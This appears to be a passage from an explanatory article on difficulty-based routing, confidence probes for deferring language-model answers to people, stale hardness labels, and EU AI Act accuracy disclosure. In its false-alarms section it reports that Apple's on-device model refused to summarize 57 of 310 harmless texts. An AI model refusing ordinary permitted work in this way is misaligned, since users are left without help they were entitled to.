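| Setting | Queries deferred | Wrong answers delivered, without deferral | With deferral | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device, MedQA | 8.7% | 14.3% | 9.7% | 32% |
| Device, MedMCQA | 23.7% | 31.5% | 17.4% | 45% |
| Device, BBH | 4.2% | 11.3% | 7.4% | 35% |
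| Server, MedQA | 0% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 0% |
| Server, MedMCQA | 0% | 39.8% | 39.8% | 0% |
| Server, BBH | 2.8% | 8.7% | 6.0% | 31% |

On the device, the BBH results are impressive, since about nine in ten of the deferred answers were wrong. The zeros on the server arise because Alkiek and colleagues used the same threshold for accepting an answer and for deferring it, so only an answer from the largest model could go to a person. On the two medical tests, the system always accepted a smaller model's answer before reaching the largest model. It had set that threshold to balance accuracy against delay, and as a result it answered 18% of the questions wrongly on one test and 40% on the other.

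Those zeros understate how good the signal was. When Alkiek and colleagues fixed the share of deferred queries at 10%, the second probe left fewer wrong answers than three standard confidence measures in five of six comparisons. On the device's BBH questions, 4.9% of queries still got a wrong answer with the probe, compared with 7.6% with the probability of the generated text.

HARISSA also measured the effect of routing by difficulty. On the device, routing came within 0.8 points of the accuracy of always reasoning, averaged over the three tests, and was 2.7 times faster. The best setting there was to try a direct answer on every query and then rely on the second probe, so the first probe, which makes its estimate before the model answers, played no part. On the server, the first probe raised accuracy on MedQA from 75.5% to 81.8% by avoiding attempts with models that were too small. Like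 the first probe's estimates, hardness labels come before the answer, so they may be most useful for avoiding attempts that are likely to fail.

Operators who rent a model through an interface usually can't see its internal vectors, but they can compare repeated answers. Pandey and colleagues tried this on Apple's on-device model and withheld an answer when several samples disagreed. Confident invented answers fell from 75% to 3%, and accuracy on the remaining answers rose from 43% to 83%. The method requires several runs per query and leaves more queries unanswered.

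### Using the label and the signal together

A hardness label and a confidence signal could complement each other. Alkiek and colleagues trained a separate classifier that used only the text of the question, much as a hardness label does. It predicted whether the model would be right with an AUROC of 0.74 on BBH but only 0.53 on MedQA, where errors depend more on whether the model knows a medical fact. The second probe scored 0.92 on BBH and 0.83 on MedQA. A hardness label can't detect missing knowledge, so an operator would want the confidence signal to catch those errors.

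One way to combine them is to treat the label as the starting estimate and the signal as further evidence. In the illustrative day without reasoning, a flagged query has a 22% chance of a wrong answer and an unflagged one about 2.5%. Suppose that low confidence is three times as common among wrong answers as among right ones, and high confidence is three times as common among right answers. Multiplying or dividing the odds by three gives these chances of error:

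| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as hard | 8.6% | 46% |
| Not flagged | 0.8% | 7.0% |

A confident answer to a flagged query is then riskier than a hesitant answer to an unflagged one. An operator who defers only on low confidence would send the hesitant answer to a person and let the riskier one through. If deferring is a tenth as bad as giving a wrong answer, the operator should defer only the hesitant answers to flagged queries. If it is a twentieth as bad, the operator should defer the confident answers to flagged queries as well.

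The calculation assumes that confidence is equally informative in both groups. If models are just as sure of their wrong answers on hard tasks as of their right ones, the two flagged percentages move towards 22%, and the label matters more. But the second probe might already capture everything the label could add. Researchers could test this on BBH, which includes puzzles about tracking three, five and seven shuffled objects. They could give a classifier the second probe's estimate, the number of objects and the number of swaps, and see whether it predicts errors better than the probe alone.

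### False alarms and outdated labels

Restricting queries that the model would have answered correctly does harm that error counts don't measure. Of the 3,360 queries diverted in the illustrative day, the model would have answered 2,621 correctly without reasoning, and 941 of these weren't in the hard class. Pandey and colleagues found needless refusals in a real model, though they were unrelated to complexity. Apple's model refused to summarize 57 of 310 harmless texts (18%), while three other small models refused none. Turning on Apple's more permissive setting made no difference.

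Labels also become less useful as models improve. A proof about a single pass remains valid, but the error rate that justified a restriction can change with a new model or a different reasoning setting. Based on the results of Altabaa and colleagues, an operator who kept a cap set using single-pass tests would refuse many questions that GPT-5 could answer with reasoning.

Keeping the caps current takes regular testing. With ten task types, five sizes and 59 questions for each combination, every new model needs at least 2,950 test questions, or 5,900 if the operator tests it with and without reasoning. Daily audits can show when retesting is urgent. If 250 checks of flagged answers usually find about 55 errors but find only nine after an update, the label has lost most of its value. An operator who diverts every flagged query won't see this change unless they also run the model on a random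 sample of those queries in the background and grade the results.

### Disclosure under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require some companies to tell customers about limits of this sort. Its accuracy rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include certain tools used in areas such as recruitment and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A tool that summarizes hotel reviews would normally not count as high-risk.

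The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market, to supply instructions for use. The instructions must state the accuracy that the provider tested and that users can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. They must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights and, where appropriate, specify the input data. The input specifications could reasonably include a maximum number of records for a counting task.

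The rules on the European Commission's *Article 15* page require an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's lifetime. The instructions must state the accuracy levels and metrics. Article 13 also covers necessary maintenance, including software updates, and changes the provider planned in advance, so an outdated size limit could become a compliance problem.

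Neither article mentions computational complexity. A theorem alone wouldn't meet the duty to state an expected level of accuracy, because it gives no error rate. A measured drop in accuracy on long lists seems to be the kind of circumstance Article 13 describes. If the system in the illustrative day were high-risk, its provider could truthfully declare 96.9% accuracy overall, but a customer who mostly sends queries from the hard class would get 70% and would need to know that before relying on the system.

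These duties don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, amendments adopted in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only the one on quality management and were still developing the rest.
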